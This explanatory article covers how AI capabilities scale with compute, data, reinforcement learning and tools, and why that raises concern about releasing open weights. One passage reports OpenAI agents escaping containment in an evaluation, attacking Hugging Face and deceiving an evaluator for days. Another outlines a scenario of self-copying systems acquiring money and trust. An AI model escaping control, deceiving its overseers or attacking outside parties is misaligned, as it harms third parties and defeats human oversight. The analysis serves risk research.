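# How AI capabilities grow with compute, data and tool use, and why the extrapolations raise concern about open release

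## What is being extrapolated, and what open release means

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and can then do many kinds of task: write text and software, describe images, answer questions in law or chemistry. Over the past decade developers have widened what these systems can do by training them with more computing power ("compute") and more data, and more recently by giving them tools such as web browsers. Many researchers project these trends forward to systems that could mount serious cyberattacks, help people build biological weapons, speed up AI research itself or copy themselves from machine to machine. Some of those researchers go on to argue that developers should not let the public download such systems. The argument has five premises:

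1. Compute, data and the use of tools keep growing.
2. Capability grows with them, and it grows across many subjects at once.
3. Tools turn capability into action, because a system with tools can carry out what a system without them can only describe.
4. On present trends, AI systems will reach dangerous abilities within a foreseeable time.
5. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training, with which others can run it), nobody can recall them.

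The conclusion is that developers should withhold a model's weights once it comes near those abilities. This also depends on a value judgement, because withholding the weights means losing some uses of open models, and people who accept every premise can still weigh those uses differently.

Researchers have measured the past growth of compute and data, the rise in test scores that accompanied it, and what models can do with tools. They project that this growth will continue and that dangerous abilities are within reach. The link between inputs and capability has been measured for existing models but is a projection for models nobody has trained yet. The claim that an openly released model cannot be recalled follows from how easily people copy files, and would hold even if AI progress stopped.

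### Models, weights and agents

A model is, in effect, a very long formula. It takes an input such as a question, passes it through layers of simple calculating units, and produces an output such as an answer. The constants in the formula are called weights, and each one sets how strongly one unit acts on another. A training algorithm, not a programmer, chooses the weights. It measures the model's error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The result is a file of numbers. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model or train it further without asking its developer.

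*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research by more than 100 experts, divides the making of such a system into stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, a model learns to predict large amounts of text, images or other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training covers all later training. Developers train the model on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. They also teach it to refuse harmful requests. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to plan a trip. It also requires compute, and by 2025 developers were getting large gains from letting models use more of it on intermediate steps before answering.

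A model on its own only produces outputs. To make an agent, developers put the model in a loop with software, called a scaffold, that gives it a memory, a browser or control of a computer. The model picks an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input. Manus, a popular agent, uses this loop to search the web, write software and make online purchases.

### How fast the inputs have grown

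Training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year. Better methods also raise efficiency two- to sixfold a year, according to a 2024 estimate that Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite. If compute and efficiency both keep growing at these rates, the effective compute behind the largest models will grow 10- to 30-fold each year.

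The same report gives two figures for growth in raw compute by 2030, 125-fold in its key points and roughly 3,000-fold in the chapter that follows. Five years of fivefold growth is 5⁵, or 3,125, while 125 is 5³, so the two figures differ by two years of growth at the same rate. Both describe what is technically feasible, not what companies will choose to pay for. On current trends, the largest training run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power. A frontier run (one for the most capable models of its day) already cost about $500 million in compute at the time of writing, and projections for the next generation ranged from $1 billion to $10 billion. Investors may stop funding these runs if revenue disappoints. The supply of text is also limited. The public internet holds about 10¹³ tokens (word fragments) of high-quality text, and developers already train on datasets approaching that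 size, so they have turned to images, video and machine-generated data.

Capability has risen with these inputs, and scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, data and compute, describe part of that rise. It is harder to establish how broad the gains are. By late 2025 leading models scored above 90% on undergraduate exam questions in subjects from chemistry to law, and above 80% on graduate-level science questions. Models could still miscount the objects in a picture, and in one study they correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. Most of the evidence for gains from longer reasoning came from mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer, and experts disagreed about how far those gains would carry over to other fields. The argument against open release relies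 on them carrying over to laboratory biology, where a computer cannot check answers in the same way.

### The argument in 2023

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) contains an early version of most of this reasoning. Its 24 authors were mostly computer scientists, but they also included the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *Science* published a revised version in May 2024 as *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*.

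"Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress" noted that OpenAI's GPT-2 could not reliably count to ten in 2019, while four years later AI systems were writing software and advising on intellectual topics. As evidence that the inputs would keep rising, it said that technology companies held enough cash to scale up the latest training runs by a factor of 100 to 1,000. At fivefold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes just under three years and a thousandfold a little over four, so this was in effect a claim about the second half of the 2020s. The paper added that AI assistants were already helping to program and to collect data for the next systems, and that its authors saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level. It did not fit a curve or predict when any particular ability would arrive, but it asked readers to take seriously the possibility that generalist systems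 would outperform people in many critical domains "within this decade or the next".

The paper's example of tool use was OpenAI's GPT-4, which was not autonomous by itself. Developers quickly adapted it to browse the web, design and run chemistry experiments, and operate software, including other AI models. The paper also considered advanced autonomous systems, which do not yet exist. If an attacker or an accident gave such a system undesirable goals, it might gain people's trust, acquire money and copy itself across server networks like a computer worm. The paper based this argument on what such a system could do if it had the skill, with the worm as precedent, and did not estimate how likely it was.

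The requests were more concrete. Companies and public funders should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Regulators should require developers to register models and report incidents, and should protect whistleblowers. They should also have access to advanced systems before deployment, to test whether the systems can replicate themselves, break into computers or make pandemic pathogens widely accessible. Developers should be legally liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented. Until rules were in place, companies should publish if-then commitments, which specify the safety measures they would take if a model showed a particular dangerous ability. For exceptionally capable future models, governments should be ready to license development or pause it.

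The paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues does not mention open weights. Its closest recommendation is that governments prepare to "mandate access controls" for exceptionally capable models and to require security that would withstand state-level hackers. Neither would do much for a model that anyone can download, so a reader can infer a position on open release, but the paper does not state one. Its argument is about frontier development as a whole, and extending it to a rule about publishing weights requires the separate point that publication is irreversible.

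### The range of progress to 2030

The 2026 report is more cautious than the 2023 paper about where the trends lead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues set out four scenarios with the OECD and called all of them plausible.

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | What would bring it about | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quick at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable and dependent on human support | Larger training runs stop paying off, investment drops, or no major new methods arrive | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off after 1960 |
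| Progress slows | Useful assistants that keep track of longer tasks but learn new skills poorly | More compute still helps, but less than before; energy, data and hardware run short | Antibiotic discovery after its "golden era" |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that finish many month-long digital tasks under high-level direction | Inputs keep growing and new methods fix present weaknesses | Moore's law in computer chips |
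| Progress accelerates | Equal to or better than people at cognitive work, though mostly behind in physical work | Algorithmic breakthroughs, with AI systems contributing more and more to AI development | DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

The report assigns no probabilities to the four scenarios and finds little expert consensus on which is most likely. It does cite a pilot study of something close to the fastest scenario, in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction.

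A range this wide weakens any claim that a given ability will arrive by a given year. It weakens the broader worry less, because a model can be dangerous in one area before it is generally competent. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those models were much less capable than the expert collaborators in the third scenario. The report used only evidence published before December 2025, so its descriptions of "current" systems apply as of that date.

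### Capability, propensity and risk

The scenarios describe what AI systems might be able to do, not the harm they would cause. A locksmith has the capability to open her neighbour's front door, but most locksmiths have no propensity to open doors uninvited. The risk to the neighbour combines the chance of a break-in with the damage it would do, so it depends on her skill, her inclinations, her opportunity and what he keeps in the house.

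Bengio, Clare and colleagues use the same distinction for loss of control, by which they mean AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Loss of control would require sufficient capability, a propensity to use it harmfully, and an environment that gives the system access and permissions. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the necessary capabilities, particularly the ability to work autonomously for long periods.

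That judgement was soon outdated. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of their containment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. A United Nations scientific panel of 40 experts examined the episode in a report of 21 September. ABC Color's *El jaqueo de OpenAI a Hugging Face refleja pérdida de control* (2026) reported that the agents had cooperated over several days to deceive an evaluator and hide the deception. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reported that Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together in a real system.

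This is stronger evidence about propensity than a staged laboratory test, since nobody had instructed the agents to attack an outside company, and they identified the actions as unauthorised in their written reasoning. But the evaluation was a hacking exercise, so it is a poor guide to how often agents would do such things in ordinary work. People eventually stopped the attack, but the panel replied that one success gives no assurance about more capable agents.

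### From closed service to open source

The models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unnamed pre-release model, were both under OpenAI's control. After something goes wrong, a developer with that control can update safety filters, watch for suspicious use, revoke a customer's access or shut the system down, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out. How many of these options the developer keeps depends on how it released the model, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues arrange the types of release in steps.

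| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted | Use the model through a particular app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API (a programming interface) | Send requests to the model from their own software | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train the model further through the developer's service | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
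| Open-weight | Download the weights, then run and modify the model themselves | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code | Also study how the developer trained the model; fully open if there are no limits on use | BLOOM, whose licence does limit use |

The first four levels all count as closed here, because every request passes through a service that someone can monitor and switch off. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that most open models come with only their final weights, without the training data or source code. Meta's Llama models, for example, have a restrictive licence and no training code. Many commentators nevertheless call every level after the fourth "open source". The difference between open weights and open source matters a good deal to a researcher who wants to know how a model came to behave as it does, but much less for misuse, because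 the weights are enough to run and alter a model, and a licence is unlikely to deter a criminal.

Publishing a model's weights also lets anyone who holds them train away its refusals. How the model is used then depends on that person's intentions rather than on the model's own propensities. Hosting sites can take down a harmful copy, which deters casual users, but they cannot reach copies that people have already saved. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone adopt it.

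Experts disagree about open release. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, expected it to become "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise". Other observers noted that developers became secretive around the time their models became commercially valuable. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* also cites a poll in which AI experts were split on whether to ban future open-source models that could be used to create weapons of mass destruction.

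*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course in which developers release a model's weights in tiers, according to demonstrated safety and the risk in context. This approach requires more from testing than a closed release does. Evaluators have to examine both the developer's original model and the versions others could make from it, and they have to finish before the first download.

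## What more training compute and data do to a model

Developers can predict quite well how far a model's error will fall when they train it with more compute and data, but they are much worse at predicting what the model will then be able to do. This error, called the loss, measures how badly the model guesses the next token of a text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The model's loss is the average over many tokens. It would be 0 if the model always gave the right token a probability of 1, and 0.69 if that probability were always one half.

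### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (weights) on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They found that loss follows power laws, so multiplying an input by a fixed factor also multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. When model size is the only bottleneck, loss is proportional to N^-0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. The exponent was -0.095 for data. For compute it was -0.050, provided the developer splits the compute well between model size and data, so ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Scale mattered much more than the design of the network. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

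The compute needed to train a model depends on the model's size and the amount of training data. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The whole training run therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

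A developer with a fixed compute budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. They calculated that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this approach. OpenAI trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind trained Gopher, with 280 billion, on only about 300 billion tokens each.

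In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. They attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the model and which developers usually reduce during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for reducing it in every run, so the shorter runs looked worse than they would have with a schedule of the right length. Many of their models were also very small.

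Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same training compute as Gopher and was a quarter of the size, but it beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. This gave developers a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. Many developers now train smaller models on far more data than the rule suggests, because smaller models cost less to run.

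The 2022 paper also contains the best-known scaling formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because human writing is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

### A worked example

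Training a model with ten times as many parameters as Chinchilla on ten times as many tokens takes a hundred times as much compute, because compute is proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens.

| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (6ND) | 5.9 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
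| Loss from limited size (A/N^α) | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Loss from limited data (B/D^β) | 0.163 | 0.086 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.81 |

Using a hundred times the compute lowers the loss by only about 6%, because most of the original loss was unavoidable. The avoidable part halves, from 0.25 to 0.12. Another hundredfold increase would halve it again and bring the predicted loss to 1.75. Each hundredfold increase therefore lowers the loss by a smaller amount than the last, but under the formula the loss never stops falling.

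The constants were slightly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI recovered 240 of the training runs by reading the position and colour of each point on a published chart. They fitted the same formula again and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The original fitting software had stopped too early because Hoffmann and colleagues combined the errors incorrectly, as one of the lead authors later confirmed. The new constants imply about 20 tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

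With the new constants, the loss in the example falls from about 1.97 to about 1.89. The general pattern is the same, but the drop is 0.09 instead of 0.12. The new estimate of E alone has a standard error of 0.03, so a forecast to two decimal places is more precise than the data allow.

The larger model in the example is also well beyond the evidence, with over 40 times as many parameters as the largest models behind the formula, which had about 16 billion. *Skaling* (2026) compared the Chinchilla formula with an alternative on the same training runs. On one set of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error was 0.77 inside the fitted range and 2.46 far outside it. The alternative's errors were 0.41 and 2.32, clearly better inside the range but only slightly better far outside it. On a different selection of runs, the Chinchilla formula's error far outside the range was 9.82, against 1.57 for the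 alternative. How well a scaling law extrapolates can therefore depend heavily on which runs researchers fitted it to.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter so much

A model with a loss of 1.94 gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% on average (a geometric average), and a model with a loss of 1.81 gives it about 16%. This small difference multiplies with each token, so the probability that the model assigns to a typical passage of 100 tokens rises by a factor of about 200,000.

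The average also doesn't show where the improvement happens. Many tokens are so easy that a small model already gets them right, and others are almost impossible to guess. A few depend on a particular skill, such as the number that follows an equals sign. Suppose one token in a hundred depends on such a skill, and the model's probability for those tokens rises from 1% to 90%. The model has in effect learned the skill, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.045. The fall in the worked example could come from two or three such changes, or from slightly better guesses everywhere. The loss alone doesn't show which of these happened, and this is the main reason it predicts particular abilities poorly. The same arithmetic suggests that a developer could remove a dangerous skill by filtering biological data out of the training set, with little effect on overall loss.

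The improvements extend across many subjects because the training text covers many subjects. Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text that differed from the training data. The loss on this text was higher than the loss on the training text by a roughly constant amount, and both fell together.

For example, Gopher needed 0.691 bits to encode each byte of ordinary web text, while Chinchilla needed 0.667, an improvement of about 3.5%. Chinchilla was better on all 19 types of text that Hoffmann and colleagues compared, including computer code, patents and medical abstracts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. Chinchilla also used a slightly better training algorithm, which may account for part of the gain, but it is hard to explain such a broad improvement by one or two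 new tricks.

### The dispute over emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that some abilities do not improve as smoothly as loss does. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Nobody can predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the scores of smaller models, because those scores stay near zero until the ability appears. Developers might therefore get no early warning of a dangerous ability from those scores.

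*Agentic Large Language Models* summarises the best-known reply, by Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), who traced the jumps to the way researchers keep score. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and the model only gets credit if every token is right. If its chance of getting each token right is independent of the others, the scores look like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
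|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As models grow, the left-hand column could rise steadily while the right-hand column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A researcher who recorded the share of correct tokens would see gradual improvement.

This probably doesn't explain all of the jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that smoother measures remove some of them and leave others. For example, when researchers train the same model several times from different random starting points, the results can fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without it. The average over many runs may then rise gradually and hide this split.

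This disagreement matters less for open release than it might seem. Someone who uses a model to write software needs the whole program to work, so the all-or-nothing score often reflects real use better. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the practical jump still happens, but evaluators may be able to predict it by measuring partial success in smaller models. If some abilities really do appear abruptly, even those measurements would give no warning, and the developer would have to test the finished model before publishing its weights.

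### Predicting test scores from compute

Researchers have since tried to forecast task performance directly. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual method, which predicts loss from training compute and then predicts the benchmark score from that loss. Researchers often measure the loss as the model's error on the benchmark's own questions instead of on general text. This avoids some of the averaging problem, but they must then fit separate constants for every benchmark.

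*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits a simple formula that predicts benchmark accuracy directly from training compute, and reports that accuracy rises predictably. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that performance improves steadily with scale on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few, so no simple formula fits them all. It instead uses a neural network trained on the past scores of openly available models. On 66 tasks, the network predicted accuracy with an average error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the conventional approach.

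These results are compatible. The conventional forecast works reasonably well for many benchmarks, with an average error of only 3.56 points, but it is less reliable for individual tasks that depart from the usual pattern. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that the reliable forecasts come from controlled settings, and that post-training can change scores substantially even when pretraining compute stays the same. Developers who train on the test tasks, or on similar ones, can also make performance look more predictable than it is.

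All of these methods have difficulty forecasting dangerous abilities. A forecast needs a test with a clear score and results from a series of models. Both exist for undergraduate exam questions. But evaluators have few direct measurements of a model's ability to help someone produce a biological weapon, and they cannot have someone try to make one as a test. Success on 66 public benchmarks is therefore decent evidence that general competence will keep rising with compute, but weak evidence about when a particular dangerous ability will appear.

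### How fast training compute has grown

Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, compute doubles every 5.2 months, and the total increase since 2020 is about 10,000-fold.

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so figures for individual models are estimates by outsiders. GPT-4, from 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model in Epoch AI's data to exceed 10²⁶. Grok 4, a few months later, took about 5 × 10²⁶, which is 25 times the estimate for GPT-4, or close to fourfold growth a year. Grok 4's was the largest known training run when Epoch AI compiled its summary, but the summary's record for data centres is out of date, so other developers may well have passed Grok 4 too.

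The best models have followed this trend less closely than the largest ones have. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although it performed better on many useful tasks.

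Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then made post-training much more productive. To illustrate, Epoch AI supposes that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training. With the new methods, a developer could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, varies by benchmark, and applies only to the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

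GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when it was released in February 2025, but by one estimate it scored as well as its pretraining compute predicted, or slightly better. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a wave of headlines saying that larger pretraining runs had stopped improving models, which the release seemed to support. The estimate comes from *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, a post on tmychow's personal blog, which extrapolated from the scores of eight text-only Llama 3 models to a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Meta had released the eight models within eight months and in very different sizes, so they differed mainly in compute. Eight models from a different company are a weak basis for a forecast, but the result is consistent with the worked example, in which even a hundredfold increase lowers the loss by only 6%.

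GPT-5 therefore shows that a model trained with less compute can be better than one trained with more, so a regulator who watches only the size of training runs could miss a dangerous model. More compute might still have made GPT-5 better. Epoch AI expected the savings to run out within about a year, because post-training would soon make up a large share of total training compute, and predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but checking the forecast would require a good estimate of their training compute.

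### The supply of data

The scaling formula also shows what happens if developers run out of text. The larger model in the worked example has 700 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens and a predicted loss of 1.81. Spending ten times the compute on more parameters and more data lowers the loss by 0.036. If no more data is available and all the compute goes into a larger model, the loss falls by 0.021. However large the model becomes, its loss cannot fall below 1.78, because the part due to limited data stays the same.

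Developers could run short of text within a few years. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of Grok 4's size would ideally use about 40 trillion tokens. If compute grows fivefold a year, runs would reach 1.75 × 10²⁸ operations a little over two years after Grok 4. By Hoffmann and colleagues' projections, a run that size would ideally use 292 trillion tokens. That is nearly all public human text, which Villalobos and colleagues (2024), also at Epoch AI, estimated at about 300 trillion tokens after adjusting for quality and repetition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a much lower figure of 10 trillion tokens for high-quality text, but Meta had already trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion.

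Developers can stretch the supply by using the same text more than once, which the estimate of 300 trillion already allows for. Hoffmann and colleagues went through Wikipedia 3.4 times when training Chinchilla, although their formula assumes that the model sees most text only once. Developers can also select better text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a finding by Bi and colleagues (2024) that a model needs fewer tokens per parameter when the data are better.

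Synthetic data, which other models generate, removes the limit on the number of tokens but not necessarily on what a model can learn from them. It works best where a computer can check the result. A model can write a million mathematics problems with solutions, a program can throw out the wrong ones, and a new model trained on the rest may do reliably what the first did only occasionally. Without such a check, the new model may learn the old one's mistakes. The constants in the scaling formula come from human text, so developers cannot use them to calculate how many synthetic tokens match the training value of one human token. Synthetic data also makes training compute harder to measure. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute for the larger model that produced its data, and there is no agreed answer.

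### Power, chips and money

Power is probably the least immediate physical limit. The largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt, and Epoch AI finds that companies can build a site of that size in about two years. The training run projected for 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, so developers would have to build much larger sites or spread the run over several. They would have to start some of that construction by about 2028.

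Enough chips already exist for the next step, a training run of 10²⁷ operations. Transformer reported that such a run would take at least 200,000 AI chips, which companies in 2025 preferred to use for experiments and serving customers. By November 2026, the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

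Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. The cost of the largest training runs has risen 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.5 times as much computing power each year, which together account for the fivefold annual growth in compute. Grok 4 cost around $500 million to train in 2025. If costs kept rising at 3.5-fold a year, a frontier run in 2029 would cost about $75 billion. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on all its compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. That spending has been growing fourfold a year, so a $75 billion run is possible, but only if revenue and investment grow to match.

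The harder constraint is that training compute has been growing faster than the supply of chips. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, half the rate of the largest training runs. Developers have outpaced the supply by taking a larger share of the world's chips and by training for longer, but neither can continue indefinitely. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. The leading companies use a minority of the world's AI chips, so they have room to expand for a few years. After that, Epoch AI argues, their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production, unless the industry speeds up a build-out that already costs nearly $1 trillion a year. At 2.5-fold growth, the hundredfold increase in the worked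 example would take five years instead of three.

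## Capability added after pretraining: reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers can make a pretrained model much more capable by training it further with reinforcement learning or by letting it use more compute on each answer. These methods became central to AI progress after OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also use both methods, so tests before release can underestimate what the model will eventually be able to do.

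### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. This works best when a computer can check the result, as with a mathematics problem that has a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used a typical setup in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems, writing out its reasoning before giving a final answer. A program checked only the final answer and scored the attempt 1 if it was correct and -1 if it was incorrect. The training algorithm then subtracted the average score for the problem from the score of each attempt. If 4 of the 16 attempts were correct, the average was -0.5, so each correct attempt received 1.5 and each incorrect one -0.5. The algorithm adjusted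 the model's weights to make the text of the better attempts more likely and the text of the worse ones less likely.

Developers don't tell the model how to reason. If it gets more answers right when it double-checks its steps, training will make it double-check more often. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all 16 succeed, every attempt has the average score and the model learns nothing from that problem. Developers therefore need problems that the model can already solve sometimes, which is one reason they start from a pretrained model.

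Most of the computing goes into producing attempts. In a standard run with 80 GPUs, Khatri and colleagues used 64 to generate attempts and 16 to update the weights.

### How the gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve as reinforcement learning compute increases:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share solved after using an amount of compute C, and R₀ is the share solved at the start. A is the ceiling, which the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In their largest run, B was about 1.7, which gives these values:

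| Compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 10 | 98% |

That run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours and predicted a ceiling of 64.5%. The rest of the run followed the prediction closely. They estimated from three smaller runs that the ceiling has an error margin of about 2 percentage points. A power law, the kind of formula used for pretraining, instead predicted from the same data that the model would eventually solve every problem.

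This is good evidence that developers can predict the later part of a run from the earlier part. But the second half of the run only doubled the compute, while forecasts of frontier models often involve increases of ten or a hundred times. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, and most of the experiments were in mathematics. But scores on a separate mathematics competition also rose, and a joint run on mathematics and programming gave similarly predictable curves.

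The ceiling depends on the training method and the model. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. A larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, beat the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute that the smaller model used.

Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, extrapolated further, predicting performance with up to 100 times the compute, but they studied video game agents, not language models. Raw scores in the two games were too uneven to extrapolate, so they rated the agents with Elo, as in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 220 to 240 points, which on the usual Elo scale means the stronger agent would beat the weaker one about four times out of five. In one game, however, the best model size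 did not grow steadily with compute. The researchers concluded that reliable scaling laws do not exist for every environment.

Reinforcement learning at first used only a small share of total training compute. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, with 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, equal to 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI then increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar increase between Grok 3 and Grok 4. Starting from R1-Zero's level, a developer could increase reinforcement learning about 27-fold before it used as much compute as pretraining. After that, it could not grow much faster than the total training budget.

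### Whether training adds skills or sharpens them

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that an untuned model could match or beat the tuned version if both had many attempts at each problem. This suggests that reinforcement learning mainly makes the model more likely to use solutions it could already find.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied reinforcement learning with chess, where they could control all the training data. They pretrained small models on human games, showed them examples of reasoning, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, the training mostly reinforced correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the models had almost never made, but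 it also reinforced some wrong ones. Larger models got better at solving a puzzle on the first attempt, but their chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts barely changed.

Evaluators testing a model before release can look for hidden abilities by giving it many attempts at a task. This can reveal existing skills that further training would sharpen, but it may miss new skills that further training would produce. The chess results suggest that training does both, so many attempts would reveal some but not all of what further training could achieve.

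Shen and colleagues also found that a model's pretraining loss was a good predictor of its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning. The same pattern held for a mathematics model with 1 billion parameters. These models are tiny by frontier standards, but the result suggests that anyone who has a better pretrained model can get better performance from the same amount of reinforcement learning.

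### Using more compute on each answer

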